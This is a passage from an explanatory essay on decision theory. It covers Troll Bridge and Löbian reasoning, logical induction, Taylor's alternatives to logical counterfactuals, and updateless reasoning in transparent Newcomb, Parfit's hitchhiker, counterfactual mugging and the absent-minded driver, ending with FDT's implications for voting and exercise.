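6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent wades.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, which makes it reason as if crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, since the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

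A commenter thinks the reasoning is sane because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, and only an inconsistent system could prove that. Demski compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it. The player can't know that the move is mad until she has worked out where it leads. If she rejects it before then, she might be avoiding a good move simply because she always avoids it.

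The agent makes a clearer mistake in a version where it can weigh risks. It gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If it is provable that crossing yields −10, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. If it crossed, it would therefore be because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

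An agent that was unsure about its own logic would cross if it put the chance of an explosion below 50%. If an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, it would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of one. The agent in this version refuses in both cases because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem. Crossing is a sign of a fault in the agent, just as smoking is a sign of the lesion, and the agent avoids the sign. FDT handles both cases if its graph is right. If no arrow runs from the agent's function to the consistency of PA, supposing that the function outputs "cross" doesn't change the probability that PA is inconsistent, so the agent crosses. Step 2 of the argument no longer applies because the agent isn't relying on a proof about its payoff. But someone has to supply the graph, which the search for proofs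 was meant to replace.

According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an agent can easily escape the troll by using counterfactuals, causal or logical, that can differ from its conditional beliefs. The agent then no longer assumes that what it expects on learning that it has crossed is what it should expect from crossing. Demski objects that when these two expectations differ, a bookmaker may be able to sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall.

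Another option is to drop the assumption that a proof makes the agent certain. The agent could then keep some doubt about the proof that crossing is disastrous, but Demski would like a principled reason to doubt this proof and not others. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for belief more generally, offering two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. It shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, because these logics satisfy the theorem's conditions. An agent with consistent beliefs would still need a way to compare actions it won't take.

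Demski also suggests giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, which is undefined for actions the agent is certain it won't take. If conditional probabilities are basic instead, the agent can have a sensible expectation about crossing even when it is certain it won't cross. He claims that an agent much like an EDT agent could then solve both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

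Dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Changing the agent's default action would block the original argument, but one can change the troll's rule to match. Eisenstat's example also counts against a different approach, which roughly treats an implication as a real counterfactual if its proof is much shorter than its rivals' proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version, in which the agent gets 10 for crossing if PA is consistent, 0 for crossing if it isn't, and 5 for staying put. Again, the implication with the short proof is not one that anyone would intuitively accept as a counterfactual.

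### Probabilities for sentences nobody has proved

An agent that relies on proofs can't judge how likely a sentence is when it has neither proved nor disproved it. Logical induction, which *Operationalizing FDT* draws on for its graphs, assigns probabilities to such sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain it as a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the agent's probability for the sentence. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast algorithm and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits over time.

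For example, suppose the agent keeps pricing "the next digit of π is 7" at 50 cents, while only about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader could sell a share for each digit and gain about 40 cents on average per share, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor must therefore learn to lower its price, even for digits it hasn't had time to calculate.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction values shares across all the ways of assigning truth values that respect basic logic. A sentence that can't be proved or refuted can therefore have a price above 0, and the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. If the market paid out only when someone proved a sentence, its prices would instead estimate whether the sentence was provable.

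An agent could use these prices to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. But the traders who set them learn only from the actions the agent takes. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet was correct, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Other traders may make better predictions, but they don't have enough money to move the price. With some logical inductors, the agent therefore keeps taking the $5 forever.

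*Logical Induction* (2016) shows that prices can't converge to 0 for sentences consistent with the axioms. This doesn't help with the $10, because once the agent has taken the $5, PA can refute the sentence that it took the $10 that day. In a later post, Benson-Tilsen proposes training logical inductors on counterfactuals, but his guarantee covers only the actions the agent actually takes. He writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

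The agent could instead take a random action on a small proportion of days. The rich trader would then lose money whenever the agent took the $10 and got $10, and the agent would learn to take the $10 on ordinary days. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Exploring can also be dangerous if a single bad action would be disastrous.

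A more basic problem is that exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day and explores on 1% of days. The predictor knows its habits but can't tell when it will explore. As long as the agent usually takes only box B, the predictor fills it, so the agent gets $1,001,000 when it explores by taking both. It learns that taking both pays $1,000 more and switches to two-boxing. The predictor then leaves box B empty, so when the agent explores by taking only that box, it gets nothing instead of $1,000. Its experience favours two-boxing throughout, and it ends up with $1,000 on most days.

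Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants a guard who wouldn't steal. The applicant might gain from an occasional random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. If she concludes from this that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a habit, the interviewer will notice and won't hire her.

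Exploration doesn't defeat the troll either, if he also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. *Troll Bridge* reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 on each ordinary crossing, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. Demski omits the details of this argument. An agent that gave up logical reasoning altogether and learned only from rewards could keep crossing if it started out confident enough that crossing was safe.

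### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on logical induction, thinks these difficulties are a reason to stop looking for a theory of impossible suppositions. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then chooses action X over action Y. The robot would like to say it could have chosen Y, but A can only output X.

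One alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. Both actions were open only in the sense that the robot didn't yet know what it would do. While it was uncertain, it could compare statements of the form "if I take this action, I get at least this much", which is essentially what a proof-based agent does.

The drawback is that these comparisons depend on who makes them and when. Suppose an observer with a faster computer already knows that an agent will take the $5. For her, every statement of the form "if it takes the $10, it gets $X" is true, so she can't use such statements to judge whether the agent chose well. The agent can't use them either once it has worked out its own output. Taylor also accepts that this approach probably needs the chicken rule, and so has a problem with Troll Bridge.

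She prefers a second alternative, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had chosen Y on seeing "A", it would have had a different policy. A program can have only one policy, so the robot's source code would also have been different, such as "B", and it wouldn't have seen "A". This supposition involves no contradiction. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can therefore consider taking the $10 without the chicken rule, even if it has a proof that program A takes the $5, because an agent that took the $10 would have been running a different program.

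This approach requires the agent to reason backwards in time. If its code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something earlier must have led them to do so. This could help with twins that come from the same source code, since the programmers would have changed both. But if two teams had written the same program independently, the other twin might still run the old program, which is also the problem with the non-rigid reading of "my decision function".

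Demski replies that the most plausible world in which the agent has different code may be very different from ours. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left always yields $10. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience, and such programs may exist mostly in strange worlds where going right pays $100. The agent would then go right and get $5. In another version of the objection, the agent keeps imagining programs that make rare exceptions, some of which exist in very lucky worlds. If it goes right about 10% of the time to match them, it averages $9.50 instead of $10. Demski admits that he is guessing how such an agent would reason, since Taylor hasn't given a full decision procedure.

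Taylor answers that keeping the code fixed is even stranger. If the agent supposes that a program that maximises money goes right, it must also suppose that going right maximises money. She finds it easier to suppose that the program has some other goal or isn't a maximiser at all. That seems a reasonable guess about why a program went right, but the agent needs to work out what it would get by going right, which shouldn't depend on why an unusual program would do so. Taylor expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. She thinks the smoking lesion would be a good test, but isn't sure she has the right concepts to analyse it yet.

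## Should an agent act on what it has observed, or on the plan it would have made beforehand?

When Taylor's robot considers a different choice, it supposes that it would also have seen different source code. An FDT agent reasons in much the same way about all her observations, which can lead her to turn down money she can see.

In equation (4), the observation only determines which node she intervenes on. She sets the output of FDT(P, G, full) if she sees a full box and the output of FDT(P, G, empty) if she sees an empty one, using the same probabilities P in both cases.

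### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares give a numerical example of Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is again right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents who see that box B is full take both boxes, because they value taking both at $1,001,000 and taking only box B at $1,000,000.

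The FDT agent's graph has a function node for each thing she might see. The prediction depends on the node for a full box. It also determines what she sees, and so which of the two nodes controls her act. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. When she sets the output for a full box, she gets:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

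Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She takes one box whatever q is. The terms with q cover the cases where she finds box B empty. Nothing then depends on her leaving the $1,000 behind, so she would take both boxes and the correct value of q is 1. One-boxing on a full box is therefore worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. (The paper prints the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

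A second, more important slip is in the paper's displayed formula for this case, which includes the condition OBS = full alongside the intervention, as though the agent also updated on what she sees. That condition excludes the cases where box B is empty. One-boxing is then worth exactly $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she would take both boxes, like the other agents. The calculation that follows the formula leaves the condition out, as equation (4) requires. To get FDT's answer here, the agent must therefore both intervene on the function instead of the act and decline to update on what she sees.

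Yudkowsky and Soares defend this in part by asking what the information is worth. An EDT agent takes one box when he can't see into box B. If the predictor forecasts what he will do blindfolded, wearing a blindfold raises his expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so he would pay up to $979,000 for one. An FDT agent expects $990,000 with a blindfold and $990,010 without one, because she can collect the $1,000 if she sees that box B is empty. So she would pay up to $10 to look.

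They also argue that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face this problem. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they say, it should be rational to act predictably as if one had done so. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject this step and hold that a rational agent's plans can conflict with her later choices. Both sides agree that agents who one-box when they see a full box tend to be richer, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to one-box for someone already looking at the money.

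### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same structure seems less strange in a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once they reach the city, CDT and EDT agents have nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves beforehand, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. The FDT agent sets the output of her function on reaching the city:

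Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The hitchhiker pays. Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to the one with transparent boxes. The payoffs support this, because if q is 1, subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in the transparent problem gives the hitchhiker's payoffs.

Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they answer differently because one story puts a pile of money in front of the reader and the other a death in the desert. They also note that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This second explanation counts against using the story as evidence for FDT. We could test it by replacing the driver with a machine that has the same lie detector and no use for the money. Anyone who would pay the driver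 but not the machine is probably responding out of gratitude.

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays. But *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where the agent gets nothing in return for paying. An honest predictor tells her that he tossed a fair coin, that it landed tails, and that he is therefore asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. They will never meet again, and paying has no other effects.

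CDT and EDT both tell her to keep her money, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. For an FDT agent, P still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half. When she sets the output for being asked to pay, she gets:

Paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refusing: $0

So she hands over the $100. Nesov leaves open whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

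One commenter argues for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told her that he would have given her $10,000 if she were someone who would pay on tails. She would then wish she were that sort of person, and anyone who wants to be that sort of person should, on her argument, pay when asked. Another commenter replies that the two outcomes were equally likely before the toss but aren't any longer. The two commenters are using probabilities from different moments, so their disagreement doesn't show that either has miscalculated.

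A third case is more ordinary. A lottery is selling its last two tickets at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Many people would repay him, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But as others point out, you have to go on living next to Bob. It also isn't clear that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him for a losing ticket. People's willingness to repay him may therefore have little to do with the ticket's expected value before the draw.

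A symmetric version of the mugging makes a stronger case for paying. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, and one who never pays ends up with nothing, so paying no longer requires her to accept a sure loss on tails for the sake of a better average. However, an EDT agent who updates on the coin will also pay if she is sure that she would decide alike in both cases, because paying is good evidence that she would have paid on the other side. The symmetric case therefore gives the agent a reason to treat the two choices as linked, but it doesn't show that she should stop updating.

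### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

In equation (4) the agent chooses a single action, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which it chooses a whole policy. With transparent boxes, the best of the four policies is to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty, and equation (4) gives the same two actions. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

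Dai had already made the same change to his own theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that in the first version of updateless decision theory, the agent conditions on her action but not on her observations. Dai then found that this can prevent her from coordinating with her own copies.

In his example, a predictor has copied an agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees her number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose the same option, they get nothing.

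Copy 1 sets the function's output on the input "1". Let b be the probability that the function outputs B on the input "2". Option A is worth $10 × b to her and option B is worth $10 × (1 − b). Since nothing in the problem distinguishes the two options, b is presumably one half, and the options tie. If the function breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

An agent who chooses policies first ignores her number. She compares four policies: A on both numbers, B on both, A on 1 with B on 2, and B on 1 with A on 2. The last two tie again, at $10 each, but now any fixed tie-breaking rule works, because both copies apply it to the same list and pick the same policy. They then look at their numbers and choose different options.

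Equation (4) also succeeds if P already assigns probability 1 to the function outputting A on 1 and B on 2, since each copy then does best by playing her part. But those beliefs have to come from somewhere, and they can also lead the copies to follow a worse plan. Suppose the prize is $20 each when copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 chooses A, and still $10 each for the reverse. If P assigns probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B, copy 1 expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so she chooses A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and chooses B. They get $10 each, and neither can do better by changing only her own output, whereas an agent who compares policies finds the one that pays $20 each.

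The computation needed to compare policies grows quickly. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are 1,048,576 policies. A real agent would have to work out which of her possible observations are linked closely enough to consider together, and for that she again needs to know what depends on what.

### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle that involves a related conflict between plans and later choices. A driver will come to one or two exits on his way home. They look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. He can decide at random, continuing with probability p at each exit.

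Before he sets out, his expected payoff is 4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives him an average of about 1.33 per trip.

Now he reaches an exit, as he knew he would. On 300 trips with this plan, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he might give a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. If he keeps that probability fixed and recalculates his expected payoff, he gets 0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p), which is highest when p is 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only 1 per trip.

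He might instead account for how his chance of being at the first exit, 1/(1 + p), depends on p. The best value of p is then about 0.53, which averages about 1.28 per trip. A commenter on Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explains that this calculation wrongly counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, although the driver makes that trip once and gets one payoff. In effect, he has maximised his average payoff per exit reached, but he wants to maximise it per trip. Milano and Perea nevertheless defend 0.53 as the result of correct Bayesian updating. They argue that any other solution leaves the driver open to a series of bets on which he is sure to lose.

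Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their analysis, the driver chooses only at the exit in front of him and treats his behaviour at the other exit as given. He does better by continuing here if he would continue there with a probability below 2/3, and by exiting if that probability is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 he is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

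Dai finds this more complicated than necessary. In some problems of this kind, it also allows several plans when only one is best. If the driver can't randomise, it allows none, because a driver who always leaves would gain by continuing this once, and one who always continues would gain by leaving this once. Yet always continuing is the better plan, since it pays 1 and always leaving pays 0. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember the plan he made at the start, or work it out again, and carry it out.

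FDT gives Dai's answer because the driver's function receives the same input at both exits, so setting its output to "continue with probability p" changes what he does at each of them. He evaluates this choice using P, which dates from before the trip, so he maximises 4p − 3p² and continues with probability 2/3. He never has to estimate which exit he is at. Dai does not find this a satisfying account of what the driver should believe.

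Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the conflict comes from a disputed way of updating. He compares the driver with Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and "halfers" think it should stay at 1/2. The 0.6 above comes from updating as thirders do. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so a halfer who reaches one learns nothing about which route he will take. His expected payoff for each p and his best plan are therefore the same as they were at the start.

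In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT. Schwarz discusses two chapters of the book in his notes, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He writes that planning and acting might be expected to agree when the agent's basic desires stay the same, she updates by ordinary conditioning, and she knows that she updates this way and will choose rationally at each point. The driver's forgetfulness violates the second condition. Someone facing the counterfactual mugger seems to meet all three, but her best plan still conflicts with her later choice. This is probably because the predictor rewards her on heads for what she would have done on tails, so the plan has effects that her actual payment doesn't.

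### How early should the prior be?

In most decisions, it makes no difference whether an agent updates or follows her earlier plan. A policy π assigns an action π(x) to each possible observation x, which has probability P(x). If what happens after x depends only on π(x), the policy's expected value is the sum, over all x, of P(x) × E(V | x, π(x)). Each action appears in only one term, so the best policy assigns to each x the action that looks best after updating on x. For example, a blackjack player who fixes a policy before the deal will play every hand just as an updating player would.

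The two approaches diverge when an action appears in more than one term. With transparent boxes, what the agent would do on seeing a full box also affects P(full). In the mugging, what she would do on tails affects her payoff on heads. In such cases, what she does can depend on the date of P, which equation (4) leaves open. Suppose the mugger tosses his coin at noon, the agent sees it land tails, and he explains the deal five minutes later. She pays if P dates from 11:59, but if it dates from 12:01, heads has a probability of 0 and she keeps her money.

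Choosing the earliest possible prior might let an agent benefit from deals about facts she has since learned, but it also makes her account for predictors she will never meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines an anti-mugger, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability p to meeting the anti-mugger and 1 − p to meeting the mugger. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 0.33. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or about 0.31, by counting the payment as $1,000.) If her prior makes the two equally likely, she should refuse even when she can see that she has met the mugger.

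That commenter poses a dilemma. If the agent uses the prior she had before she knew whom she would meet, she ignores what she now knows, which seems wrong. If she uses everything she knows, including how the coin landed, she refuses to pay. She is sure to pay only if her prior includes the meeting with the mugger but not the result of the toss. One reply is that a mugger with an anti-mugger watching is less likely than a mugger alone, and that for every watcher who rewards refusal there may be another who rewards payment. This may well be right, but it depends on claims about which predictors are likely, and FDT doesn't provide these.

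The choice of prior also affects what an FDT agent can learn. She can respond to evidence, since her policy might be to bet on heads after seeing a coin land heads 90 times out of 100. But evidence can't always stop a mistaken prior from affecting her choices. Suppose her prior P gives a probability of 0.001 to a world where a predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would leave a $100 bill lying in the street in a world without predictors. She finds a $100 bill after establishing that her own world has no predictors. By her prior, leaving it is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 and taking it is worth 0.999 × $100 = $99.90, so she leaves it. An updating agent with the same prior would have already ruled out the other world and would take the bill.

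Further evidence about her own world can't change the FDT agent's mind, because she isn't mistaken about which world she is in. To decide differently, she would have needed better probabilities from the beginning. A programmer could try to give a machine a sensible prior, but people learn much of what they know about probability as they go along, and it isn't obvious that a person has an original prior to go back to.

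### Facts the agent has worked out for herself

An agent also learns by thinking. Suppose the mugger uses the hundredth decimal digit of π instead of a coin. He asks for $100 if the digit is odd and gives $10,000 if it is even, again only to someone who would have paid had it been odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit might give each possibility a probability of one half, so a policy of paying would have an expected value of $4,950. Once she calculates that the digit is 9, paying looks like a loss of $100.

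Equation (4) keeps the observation x out of P, but P also covers mathematical claims, and it is unclear whether P should include what the agent has just calculated. The argument for treating the digit like a coin is that she would gladly have signed a contract to pay before doing the calculation. One argument against is that the digit is not even in any possible world, so nobody could have received the $10,000. This distinction may matter less than it seems to, because Nesov stipulates that his coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically every branch of reality, and the case for paying is supposed to still hold.

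A more practical worry is that a mugger can look up digits of π in advance. If the agent assigned a probability of 50% regardless of the digit, he could always choose one that she loses on and collect $100 each time. To avoid this, she has to consider how he chose the digit, which may itself require some mathematics. She also can't ignore all the mathematics she has worked out, because she needs arithmetic to calculate the $4,950. One could take P from an early stage of a logical inductor, before it has settled the digit. But if the stage is too early, it won't have settled simple sums either, and she would choose her policy using unreliable estimates of what each policy earns.

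Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can lose by thinking too much. The only change is that she has far more computing power than the predictor. He can't simulate her, but he can reason about her. He expects her to simulate him, learn his prediction, treat the contents of box B as settled, and take both boxes whatever he predicted. So he leaves box B empty. She simulates him, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to simulate him could have had $1,000,000.

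This resembles the problem with transparent boxes, except that the agent calculates what is in the box instead of seeing it. The predictor could easily foresee a policy of taking one box whatever the simulation shows, and he would fill the box. If the agent's graph has an arrow from her function to his prediction, equation (4) already gives this result, because the intervention overrides whatever she has calculated about the box. But the arrow is hard to justify. A proof-based agent has to prove that one-boxing leads to a full box. It may be unable to, because the predictor relies on the agent using only a small part of its computing power, and the agent can't assume this while it is still searching for proofs.

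Some critics think the puzzle is unfair, since a predictor who will leave the box empty regardless is no more responsive to the agent than a rock. But he is responding to her if he left it empty because he worked out how she reasons. Another suggestion is that she should decide not to simulate him. That would work if he could foresee her decision, but it requires a theory of when to stop thinking, which neither equation (4) nor the usual proof-based agents include.

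Logical updatelessness is the general idea of choosing a policy without relying on the mathematics one has worked out. Dai lists it as an open problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) and writes that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version work. Agents who ignore more of what they could work out may also end up racing each other to commit first.

### Values that refer to oneself

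Even an agent with a satisfactory prior may not endorse her earlier plan if what she wants has changed. This can happen simply because her values refer to herself. Suppose an agent cares only about her own money and learns that a machine will copy her tonight. Tomorrow, copy 1 can either keep $10 or have $100 go to copy 2. Today, the agent thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either copy, so a policy of giving the money to copy 2 is worth $50 to her and a policy of keeping it is worth $5. Once copy 1 wakes up and learns which copy she is, she prefers to keep the $10.

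Dai calls such values indexical, after words like "I" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when. He says they aren't reflectively consistent, meaning an agent who has them would want to replace them. Today's agent would do better by editing herself so that both copies care about the total. Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by assigning utility to whole histories of the world, without identifying anyone in them as "me". However, people do seem to care especially about themselves, and Dai doesn't know what the theory should prescribe for them.

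Equation (4) has the same gap. V can represent the money that goes to a particular person, such as Ann, but before the copying there is no fact about which of tomorrow's two people is the one whose money V should represent. One response is that the agent ought to care about both copies, and that failing to do so is like preferring a small reward now to a larger one later and regretting it. On this view, a rational agent would settle the disagreement between her copies in advance. This response is harder to defend to copy 1, who may agree that the bargain would have been good yesterday but ask why that should matter to her now.

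The same question comes up with the counterfactual mugger. Someone who refuses to pay might say she cares only about what happens in the world she turns out to be in. She hasn't miscalculated, since the $10,000 on heads is worth nothing to her once she knows the coin landed tails. Before the toss, she would still have wanted to bind herself to pay, so her values aren't reflectively consistent either.

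Dai's 2023 list extends the point to puzzles like Sleeping Beauty. In updateless decision theory, the dispute between halfers and thirders becomes a difference in preferences, for example over how much weight to give a world where one wakes up twice. Dai asks whether that is right and, if it is, where such preferences come from.

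## What does the theory recommend in ordinary decisions such as voting?

Few people will ever meet a copy of themselves or someone who can foresee their choices, but Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT also matters in everyday life. They end their paper with two examples, voting and exercise.

### Ten voters

In the first example, an agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth. She receives $1,000,000 if she and nine other people all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if all ten know that they all follow CDT, none will vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. FDT agents will vote, because each recognizes that the others reason as she does.

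Suppose that if her function outputs "vote", each of the other nine votes with probability r, independently of the rest. Voting is then worth:

r⁹ × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Staying at home is worth nothing, so she should vote if r⁹ is above 0.001, that is, if r is above about 0.46. On average, voting gains her $953 if r is 0.5 and loses her $738 if r is 0.4.

The others might vote because they share her function or for some other reason. If each shares it with probability s, and otherwise votes with probability c, then r = s + (1 − s) × c. If they would otherwise stay at home, c is 0 and s must be above 0.46. If c is 0.2, s must be above about 0.33. If c is above 0.46, she should vote even if s is 0, and so should a CDT agent.

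In the twin dilemma, s only had to exceed 0.001. The threshold is much higher here because all nine people have to vote and we treat their choices as independent. Suppose instead the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that all nine learned decision theory from her own teacher and reason exactly as she does, and that otherwise none of them will vote. Each of them still has only a 1% chance of voting, but either all nine vote or none do, so voting is worth $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 to her. If their choices were independent, the chance of all nine voting would be one in a billion billion.

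### A large election

In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky imagines a region where Kang lost the last election to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A voter is deciding whether to spend an hour reading about the candidates and another driving to the polls. Under CDT, she considers only the effects of her own vote, which almost certainly won't change the winner. Under what Yudkowsky calls logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT, she is in effect deciding for everyone whose decision is closely enough linked to hers. Kang lost by 613 votes, so if 700 of his supporters stayed home because of the same reasoning, he would have won if they had decided to vote.

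Yudkowsky says she should weigh the burden on this whole group against the consequences of all of them voting. But V in equation (4) is her own utility, so other people's time counts only if she cares about it.

Science News' *Counting how votes count* gives the example of a voter who would be $20,000 richer if her candidate won. If her vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding the result, it is worth a fifth of a cent to her. Now suppose 10,000 supporters of her candidate, including her, share the same decision function and will all vote if it outputs "vote". If this group is small compared with the range of likely margins, it is about 10,000 times as likely as one voter to decide the election. Voting is then worth about $20 to her, so she should go if the trip costs her less than that.

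But people who share her reasons for voting may not share her politics. If 5,200 of the 10,000 support her candidate and 4,800 support his opponent, her candidate gains only 400 votes overall, and voting is worth 80 cents to her. Yudkowsky suggests that her decision whether to vote may be linked to the decisions of one group and her choice of candidate to those of a smaller one, but he treats this as an open question.

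He also points out that voting is harder for some people than for others. The same rule might lead someone who lives next to the polling place to vote and someone who lives an hour away to stay at home. That rule may be a limit on how much trouble they will take to vote. If so, the agent should ask what would happen if the limit were different.

Another difficulty is that very few voters have heard of these theories. If the agent votes because of FDT, the group of voters whose decisions are linked to hers may be too small to matter. Yudkowsky suggests instead that she has only learned to reject CDT's objection to voting, and can now decide on the same grounds as everyone else. This is hard to maintain if she relies on the calculation above, because she then, like Ann after reading about FDT, no longer decides as most other voters do.

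*A Rationalist Argument for Voting* is more optimistic. It argues that an agent's decisions probably aren't linked to those of a random trading partner, but that among millions of voters she has a much better chance of being linked to thousands. If one person in 1,000 shares her decision function, she can't count on nine particular people to share it, but an electorate of 10 million contains about 10,000 people who do.

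These people also have to be voting in the same election. *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* argues that a very large universe may contain people effectively identical to its author, whose votes will match the author's. This is an evidential argument, but FDT would also treat exact duplicates as computing the same function. But the duplicates vote in their own elections, so they add to the case for voting only if the author cares about what happens there.

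Yudkowsky says voting may still be irrational if the election won't be close, too few people's decisions are linked to the voter's, or the candidates are too similar.

### Going to the gym

In the second example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and takes a few dozen visits to the gym. She hates exercise, so skipping a scheduled visit is worth $1,000 to her. If she needs 36 visits, making them all leaves her $964,000 better off than never going.

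Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent will always skip, because he doesn't think going today is necessary or sufficient for going later. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be similar to this week's. If there are "no relevant differences" between the two, she should assume that going today means she will keep going, so she goes.

CDT may do better here than they suggest. Suppose the agent has exactly 36 weeks to get fit and must go every week. If he has been 35 times, he will certainly go once more, since that visit gets him $1,000,000. In week 35 he can foresee this, so he goes then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first week.

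Someone who wants to get fit is more likely to fail if he has no deadline and doesn't mind when he gets fit. If he expects to start going to the gym next week whatever he does today, he can skip today and still get fit. If he expects never to go again, going today is useless. He gains $1,000 by skipping in both cases, so he may put off starting forever.

FDT's advice depends on whether an agent's decisions this week and next week are outputs of the same function on the same input. Strictly speaking, the inputs differ, because by next week the date will have changed and she may have a cold. She again faces the input problem of deciding which differences are relevant.

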